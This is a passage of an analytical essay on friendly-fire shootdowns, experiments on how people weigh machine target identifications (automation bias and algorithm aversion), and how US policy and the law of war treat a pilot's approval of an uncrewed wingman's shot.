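The lead pilot decided that the helicopters were Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", and later explained that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The board thought the leader had reasonably taken the reply to mean that the wingman saw two Hinds, and it faulted the wingman for not saying that he could not identify them.

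A military judge who examined the charges against the wingman thought instead that the leader had probably announced the attack to the AWACS before the wingman answered. If so, the leader had already relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. The judge noted that the wingman had given the same order of events three times, including in a cockpit recording made about 45 minutes after the shootdown. He recommended dropping the charges, and the Air Force did so.

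The board believed the leader had relied on a confirmation nobody had given, while the judge thought he had not waited for one. In both accounts, only one person had identified the helicopters. The leader then shot down the rear Black Hawk and told the wingman to shoot down the other. The wingman did, although he had not positively identified it.

How much a second pilot helps depends on how that pilot identifies the aircraft. Suppose each pilot, looking alone, would mistake one friendly helicopter in ten for an enemy, and either can stop the attack.

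| How the second pilot answers | Friendly helicopters attacked |
|---|---|
| Judges independently | 1 in 100 |
| Accepts the leader's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently | 5.5 in 100 |
| Confirms only that there is a helicopter | 10 in 100 |

Even the top row is optimistic for 1994. Both pilots had seen no IFF response and heard no mention of Black Hawks, so they were likely to make the same mistake. The leader's question to his wingman also included his own answer, "Hind". If he had first asked what the wingman saw, the wingman would have had to name a type or admit that he could not.

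One Air Force official later counted more than 130 separate mistakes that contributed to the incident. The AWACS mission crew commander, for example, had flown only one sortie in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. A court-martial acquitted the AWACS senior director. Both pilots received letters of reprimand, and the Air Force later disqualified them from aviation service for three years.

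From the next day, commanders added helicopter flight times to the air tasking order and restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters. They also gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode 4 worked before it entered the zone. Ground crews painted white stripes on the rotor blades, which made the helicopters easier to recognize from above. Most of the other changes gave fighter pilots better information before they looked.

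### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2 March 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against countries around the Gulf. At 7:03 am Kuwaiti time on 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the jets down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM did not say whether the fire came from the ground or from another aircraft.

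The rest of the story depends on unnamed sources and video. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter named at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 as the suspect and said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that one F/A-18 might have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. In June, Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) still described the single-fighter account as uncorroborated.

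Video posted online appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Nobody has authenticated it, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judged it probably genuine and thought the weapon was likely a Sidewinder, a short-range, heat-seeking missile. Sidewinders transmit nothing, so the F-15E crews might have had no warning. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members also suggested a small warhead and a shot from behind.

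Even if the video is genuine, it shows only that the pilot was near enough to see the aircraft, not whether he tried to identify it. He may have looked and mistaken it for an Iranian fighter, or he may have fired because a controller had told him it was hostile. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to TWZ that a ground controller's error might have led the Kuwaiti pilot to see "what he wanted to see", but thought even that was barely plausible.

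TWZ considered it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times at close range, but the odds depend on whether he identified each jet separately. Suppose a pilot mistakes an F-15E for an Iranian fighter once in 20 looks. Three independent mistakes would happen once in 8,000 times. But if he misidentified one jet and assumed the other two belonged with it, as controllers do in formation assessment, the chance of misidentifying all three would still be one in 20. The reports do not establish how far apart the F-15Es were or how much time passed between the shots.

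He had reason to expect an enemy. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and a Qatari F-15 shot down two Iranian bombers that same week. On 17 June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men, their faces hidden, who claimed to have bombed an American base in northern Kuwait with two F-5 fighters. According to Binnie, they said their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. An Iranian raid at that moment would help explain the mistake, but Iran has an interest in taking the credit.

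It is also unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. The former Air Force pilot said that a crew on air defence duty should send an IFF query, then identify the aircraft by eye if it got no friendly reply. In his view, even an F-15E that didn't reply would not have been a legitimate target unless it had shown hostile intent.

Some commentators have asked whether the Kuwaiti pilot attacked on purpose. TWZ called this possible but hard to believe. The accounts contain no direct evidence of his motive, and CENTCOM has described the shootdown as a mistake. Valduga (2026) reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that the Congressional Research Service listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire. The listing confirms that it was friendly fire but doesn't explain what caused it, and neither government appears to have published investigation findings.

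### A Phantom shot down in training

A pilot who recognizes an aircraft can still shoot it down by mistake if he or she misunderstands the order to fire. In 1987, during training in Europe, an F-14 from the carrier USS Saratoga shot down a US Air Force RF-4C, a reconnaissance version of the Phantom. According to *The Bizarre Story* (Parken, 2023), the F-14 was within visual range.

In an exercise, friendly aircraft play the enemy, so a pilot expects the target to be American. If the pilot then mistakes a simulated order to fire for a real one, a closer look at the target will not reveal the error, because it is the aircraft the pilot expected to see. The pilot has to question the order, for example by asking the controller whether it is part of the exercise.

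### How much a closer look can settle

These shootdowns make visual identification look less reliable than it is, because crews often turn to it only after electronic identification has failed. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft meet a patrol and 950 of them give a valid IFF reply. The patrol's pilots inspect the other 50 by eye and shoot down two that they mistake for enemies. An investigator who studied only the shootdowns would find that the visual check had failed both times, even though it had also saved the other 48 aircraft. A fair comparison would need the number of correct visual identifications too, and investigations of single shootdowns do not provide it.

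An uncrewed wingman could overcome some of the difficulties the F-15 pilots faced in 1994 by circling the target at close range and sending back a picture that the pilot could study for longer than four seconds. With the camera in the earlier example, a half-metre marking is too small to make out at 10 kilometres but would span 25 pixels at one kilometre, which is probably enough to show a simple national emblem in clear air. The target would have to be slow or unsuspecting, because an enemy fighter could otherwise shoot the wingman down long before it got that close.

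Even with a better picture, the pilot could still mistake the aircraft for whatever the wingman's label suggested. If the word "hostile" appears beside the image, the pilot is being asked to confirm an answer, as the second F-15 pilot was. The software could instead show the image first and reveal its identification only after the pilot had named the aircraft or reported being unable to tell. That would take a few more seconds, but it would restore part of the independent check that an air force loses when it replaces a human wingman.

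## How do people weigh a machine's identification in experiments?

Investigators of a shootdown usually reconstruct one decision, and they already know it was wrong. In an experiment, researchers know what every target was, control how often the machine errs, and can count both right and wrong decisions. But the participants risk nothing, and most have been students, members of the public or cadets.

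One line of experiments tested an identification aid for infantry. An interrogator on the soldier's rifle queries transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. If a target replies, the aid shows that it is friendly; if not, it shows "unknown". A soldier who sees "unknown" has the same problem as a pilot with a silent contact, and has to judge the target by its appearance and by how often the aid misses a friend.

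### Accuracy and readiness to say "hostile"

A person who calls every target hostile will identify every enemy correctly. To avoid rewarding this, researchers use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell targets apart from the willingness to give a particular answer. A hit is an enemy that the person calls hostile, and a false alarm is a friend or civilian that the person calls hostile. The two measures are

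d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A higher d′ means that the person distinguishes enemies from others better. A lower c, the decision threshold, means that the person says "hostile" more readily. The figures in this table are invented.

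| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot with no leaning either way | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| The same pilot, readier to say "hostile" | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| The same pilot with a better sensor | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same hit rate, so they would score the same on a test that counted only the enemies identified. In the second row, getting the extra hits meant killing more friends.

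The best threshold depends on how many friends are in the sky and how bad each mistake would be. A pilot who wants to minimize the total cost of mistakes should say "hostile" only if the evidence is more probable for an enemy than for a friend by at least this factor:

(friends / enemies) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If there are 90 friends and 10 enemies, and the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, the factor is 9. The pilot in the first row would call about eight enemies and 14 friends hostile. With the stricter threshold, the same pilot would call fewer than five enemies and fewer than two friends hostile. Total mistakes fall from about 16 to seven, with no change in the pilot's eyesight or the sensor.

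The threshold also shows whether people take an aid's reliability into account. Suppose a soldier uses a rifle aid among 50 friends and 50 enemies. If the aid fails to identify one friend in ten, its "unknown" targets include 5 friends and 50 enemies, and the soldier has good reason to fire readily. If it fails to identify half the friends, the unknowns include 25 friends, and the soldier should be more careful. A soldier whose threshold is the same in both cases is ignoring the aid's reliability.

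### Stating and displaying reliability

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands used this method in 2009. They varied the reliability of a simulated rifle aid and told only some participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability from experience.

In 2011 Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested displays that showed an identification aid's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, either combined with the identification or separate from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and the identification were combined. The mesh also helped them tell targets apart better than the pie chart did, although in a second experiment with still scenes it did so only when the aid was less reliable. For an uncrewed wingman, these results favour showing uncertainty in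 the hostile symbol itself rather than as a number elsewhere on the screen.

Telling people about an aid's bias does not always make them more careful. Hollands also worked on an automatic target detector whose identifications were biased. He told Motherboard, for its article *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This could be a mistake, because a user should give hostile labels less weight if the detector calls too many things hostile. Hollands added that people detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias.

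People also respond to how confident an aid seems. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people an imperfect aid for detecting targets and varied its stated confidence and whether it was an "expert" or a "novice". Participants were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert. This helps only if the confidence is justified, because a classifier that reports 97 per cent confidence about an aircraft missing from its training data would make the pilot's decision worse.

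In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 soldiers fired real rifles while wearing goggles that let through varying amounts of light. Their identification system was right either every time or 60 per cent of the time. Both visibility and reliability had a statistically significant effect, but 12 soldiers are too few to estimate the size of either effect precisely.

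### Following, missing and rejecting

Researchers also sort mistakes by what the aid did. A person who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, such as approving a shot at a friend that the wingman has labelled hostile. An error of omission is missing a problem when the aid gives no warning, as when a pilot overlooks an airliner route because the display did not highlight it. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without weighing other available evidence.

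The opposite mistake is to reject correct advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the person rejects the advice because it came from a machine. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* uses "misuse" for relying on an aid too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Disuse can also cause deaths, if a pilot ignores a correct "friendly" label or doesn't believe a correct "enemy" label on an approaching aircraft.

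Most of the newer experiments measure only commission and rejection, because the aid always gives an answer. Some of the evidence on omission comes from simulator tests in the 1990s, in which Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues found that experienced airline pilots missed events that the automation had failed to report, and also acted on a false engine-fire warning. Their training evidently did not prevent either error.

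### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In the largest of the newer experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether pictured aeroplanes belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

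Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of all the advice they received, including advice that agreed with them. The advice was right half the time, at random, so it must have contradicted about half of their answers. If almost nobody abandoned an answer the advice supported, participants changed their answer in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

Changing an answer did not necessarily make it worse. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50. People with so little reason to trust their own answers might sensibly follow an adviser that was supposedly well trained, since they could not know that its advice was no better than chance.

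People who were better at the task changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The difference was somewhat larger among the perfect scorers, whose rate was about 20 per cent for the AI described as well tested and 16 per cent for the other.

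Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicted that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI would change their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners who have learned a little about a subject. It might mean that a short introduction to AI would leave pilots more trusting than no introduction, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

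### West Point cadets

In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of the advice, and the civilians after 23 per cent.

The difference between cadets and civilians was larger for wrong AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

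Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain part of this, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The statistical adjustment allows for that difference, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

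The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the descriptions were misleading because both advisers were right equally often. A pilot who trusts a wingman's software because the air force says it is well tested can be misled in the same way if the tests did not resemble combat.

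Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate the distrust. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and four ninths of these should have come with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. About 258 of the 516 would have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of those, or 89 per cent, as rejections. Cadets who were usually right in practice are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often, so most had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

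The same difficulty affects real cases. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. But the captain received a false report that the airliner was descending. He never received the correct altitude from Aegis, so he could not have rejected it.

### Random advice about whom to kill

People deferred to the machine even more often in a simulated drone strike. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed each participant eight aerial images, one after another for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire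 a missile. Participants completed 12 rounds and never learned whether their answers were right.

The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it did not reveal that its advice was random. The table shows what happened when it disagreed.

| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
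| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the laboratory, the robot's objections were right only when the participant was wrong, which was about 28 per cent of the time. Participants would have done best to ignore the robot, but they did not know that, and on average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. When asked in the online experiment to compare themselves directly with the robot, people rated it as better at the task.

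If two sources disagree and their errors are equally likely in either direction, it is best to follow the more accurate one. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time should therefore defer to a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time and overrule one that is right 60 per cent. Holbrook's participants applied this rule but badly misjudged the machine's accuracy. Telling people how reliable the machine is is meant to correct that error.

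People also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its opinion contained no information. A wingman that repeats a network label could falsely reassure a pilot in the same way.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, people responded similarly to a life-sized humanoid and to its projected image. Online, they changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. A wingman's symbol on a screen would therefore not need a voice or a face to be persuasive.

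### Soldiers who discounted the machine

Other military samples showed little or no automation bias. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia act as gunners operating a remote weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly troops or walked past them, sometimes carrying a gun and sometimes a phone or camera. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by image-recognition software. The labels had no detectable effect on decisions to shoot.

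The trainees could see the stranger and the object, and Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they saw. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the 972 decisions were split evenly between correct, incorrect and absent labels, and about 80 per cent of the decisions were right, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be roughly six percentage points.

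A much larger study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved more strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the machine. The researchers found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

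This result shows that the participants demanded more from the machine before approving a strike. A lower approval rate would be an improvement if the machine's targets were worse, but a mistake if they were better. To measure accuracy, the researchers would need to count the wrong targets the participants approved and the right ones they refused.

People may also discount advice whatever its source. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both. The type of advice matters too. One participant in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found the machine "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". A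 pilot might accept software's identification of a target as an enemy but never let it decide whether a shot was justified.

### Why the results differ

The table compares four of these experiments by how often people deferred to an adviser who disagreed with them. As before, the figures for the aircraft experiments are double the rate of changed answers.

| Participants | Correct without advice | Gave way when contradicted |
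|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 72% | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 65% | 67% |
| Horowitz and Kahn, public | 53% in practice | About 46% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 77% in practice | About 28% |

Within each task, the more accurate group deferred to the machine less often. But accuracy does not explain why Holbrook's participants deferred more often than Horowitz and Kahn's. They may have done so because the symbol had disappeared, and they could only compare the robot's identification with their memory of it. The Australian trainees had the most to look at, and the labels had no detectable effect on them.

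A pilot with only a network track has even less evidence than Holbrook's participants, who at least had a symbol to remember. If this explanation is right, that pilot would be the most likely to accept the label, and a pilot whose own radar and camera were on the target would be the least likely. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and none varied only the amount of evidence.

### Evidence, first judgments and training

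Shereshevsky reports that, in the Israeli study, giving people more detail about the machine's reasons eliminated the gap between approval rates for human and machine intelligence. According to the abstract, explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But equal approval rates do not show that people got better at spotting wrong targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A pilot with 17 seconds per target would not have time to work through a demanding explanation.

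Another idea is to make people judge before they see the advice, as a pilot would if the wingman's picture appeared before its label. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a compulsory pause for thought, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced excessive trust in a task about planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook's own experiments and in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and many still changed their minds. These experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether answering first helped.

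The value of the pilot's first answer therefore depends on how often the pilot keeps it. In the example of two pilots inspecting a friendly helicopter, the second look lost half its benefit when the second pilot accepted the leader's answer half the time. Holbrook's participants deferred slightly more than half the time. An air force could keep more of the benefit by recording the pilot's first answer and requiring new evidence, such as another IFF query, before the pilot may change it to "hostile".

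Some evidence from outside combat identification supports training people on an aid's failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested people running a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen some of the aid's rare failures in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. The comparison of cadets with civilians is weaker evidence for training, because the two groups differed in many other ways.

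### From a screen to a cockpit

Fighter pilots know far more about aircraft than the average survey participant and have a professional reason to get the answer right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that expertise and motivation can matter. Nine of the studies it covered showed automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Some studies of experts doing realistic tasks still found the bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

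An experienced pilot may recognize a fighter in a picture or notice that a track is climbing like an airliner, but can't detect a mistake in a "hostile" symbol shown without other information. The pilot also has to fly and may be under attack, whereas Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures. Fear could make a pilot quicker to accept a hostile label, though fear of killing a friend could have the opposite effect. Participants in the Holbrook study were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

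Military trials may also measure planning rather than how people judge a machine's identification. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on an Air Force experiment that compared plans made by people and by AI in a deliberately unfamiliar scenario. The human plans took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent were viable. Such a trial can show whether software helps a staff plan faster, but not whether an operator would notice a mislabelled aircraft.

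An organization can also override its members' caution. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system, whatever they might have said about it in a survey. Early press reports about Lavender, an Israeli AI system for identifying suspected combatants in Gaza, described operators who spent only seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If an air force's rules treat a hostile label as enough to justify firing, a sceptical pilot may approve the shot anyway.

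The greatest difference between these experiments and a real wingman may be how often the machine is wrong. The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was no better than chance, while a wingman's software might be right hundreds of times before its first serious mistake. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The better aid can still be safer overall. If a system mislabels one friend in ten and pilots accept 20 per cent of those mistakes, they approve shots at two friends in 100. If it mislabels one in 1,000 and they accept 90 per cent, they approve shots at about one friend in 1,100, though they catch only one in ten of the machine's mistakes.

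## Is the approval a judgment or an endorsement of the track?

A pilot who approves a shot at a "hostile" track may have judged that the aircraft is an enemy, or may only have accepted the label. An observer could not tell which, because in both cases the software requested approval and the pilot gave it. US policy on autonomous weapons permits both. The law of war is less clear about attacks on aircraft in flight than about attacks on ground targets.

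### What Directive 3000.09 asks of the operator

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require the judgment to concern the target's identity.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. The semi-autonomous system may still find, track and identify potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, choose when to fire and guide the missile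 in its final approach.

General White's "pilot-defined parameters" could describe either a semi-autonomous or an autonomous wingman. The wingman is semi-autonomous if the pilot assigns it to one track, but autonomous if the pilot permits it to attack anything labelled hostile in a box of airspace, because the pilot has then not selected any particular aircraft. Three senior officials would normally have to approve an autonomous wingman before formal development, and three before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the exemption might cover a wingman that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed fighter.

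The directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Identifying something can mean establishing what it is or picking it out from others. Since the machine is allowed to identify potential targets, the operator's part must be to pick one out. A pilot who taps the only track marked hostile has therefore selected a target, even with no idea whose aircraft it is.

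Other clauses affect how well the operator can decide. The display must give "transparent feedback on system status", which would arguably include a warning that the wingman's IFF interrogator had failed. The services must train operators to understand the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. Data sources should be transparent to "relevant personnel", but these might be engineers or auditors, and no clause requires the display to show the evidence behind a label.

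The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it may not apply to software on a radar aircraft that labels a track and sends it to the wingman. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That could bring the radar aircraft's software under the directive.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline fell in early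 September, but on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since then, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

The US military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates a smaller role for the operator. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The Strategist reports that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, has acknowledged that fully autonomous enemy aircraft would make it harder for Western countries to maintain human supervision.

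### The duty to verify a target

The main treaty rules on verifying targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

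More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Australia, Britain and Kuwait. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Turkey and Israel have not joined. Australia is therefore the only party among the three countries whose uncrewed wingmen have fired radar-guided missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which applies to every state. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in July 2023, also requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

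These rules of the protocol are mainly for attacks that could harm civilians on land. Article 49 leaves the existing law on other air and sea combat largely as it was, and Article 57 has a separate clause for air operations that calls for "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. A group of experts convened at Harvard filled in some of the detail in a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which is influential but is not a treaty. Under the manual, attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft is a military objective, and relevant evidence includes radar signatures, IFF codes, flight behaviour and air traffic control information.

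None of this law protects a friendly fighter pilot, because the pilot is not a civilian. A mistaken attack on an ally may break the rules of engagement or the attacker's orders, but it does not by itself violate the duty to verify that a target is military.

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it said it took "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. In the earlier example, an IFF query took four of the 67 seconds available. A pilot who skipped it would have difficulty arguing that it was impracticable, except perhaps because the transmission would have revealed the fighter's position. Asking to see the wingman's evidence is feasible only if designers have provided a way to show it. A poor display could therefore reduce the pilot's legal duty, but it should not reduce that of the planners, who must also take care in choosing the means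 of attack.

The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain declared that it would apply the presumption only if substantial doubt remained after assessing the evidence. Lawyers might disagree about whether a nine per cent chance that a contact is harmless amounts to substantial doubt, particularly if an airliner could be in the area.

### The Geneva talks in November 2026

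Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported.

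The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

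Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to an uncrewed wingman that asks permission for each shot. The treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with limited or no human intervention, and a pilot's approval is an intervention. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the others. The experts have until 2028 to agree on the wording, which would determine whether an approval that only repeats the software's label counts as human control.

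### Four conditions for judging identity

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study autonomous weapons and international relations, examined 28 existing air defence systems in 2021. They argued that operators need to understand how a system chooses targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinize the system's decisions. For the narrower question of an aircraft's identity, these requirements suggest four conditions. An approval counts as a judgment about identity if the pilot has:

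1. some evidence that does not depend on the label;
2. enough time to weigh it;
3. knowledge of how the label can be wrong;
4. a real possibility of refusing.

Extra time does not help a pilot who has no independent evidence to check the track against. A pilot who doesn't know how the hostile label can be wrong may take a missing IFF reply as confirmation, as the Patriot crew may have done in 2003. The pilot's power to refuse is only a formality if the rules treat a hostile label as an order to fire, or if the wingman launches unless the pilot objects within two seconds.

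An air force can test whether its pilots meet these conditions, because a pilot who judges identity should refuse a larger share of shots at mislabelled friends than at real enemies. Suppose the software labels 100 tracks hostile and five of them are friendly. A pilot who approves every shot fires at 95 enemies and five friends. A pilot who refuses a fifth of the shots at random fires, on average, at 76 enemies and four friends, so friends are still 5 per cent of the aircraft fired at. A pilot who refuses to fire at three of the friends and five of the enemies fires at 90 enemies and two friends, which cuts the friendly share to about 2 per cent. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove that a pilot is judging identity. In the terms of the earlier experiments, the pilot who refuses at random has a d′ of zero for the tracks labelled hostile.

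The table applies the conditions to the three situations a pilot may face, assuming that the wingman waits for approval of each shot.

| Condition | Fighter's own sensors | Wingman's sensors only | Network track only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent of the label | Usually available | An IFF query, and a picture if the link can carry one | An IFF query at most, if the target is within range |
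| Time to weigh it | Often, for one target | Less, because the picture takes time to arrive | Enough for a query, but seldom for tracing the label's source |
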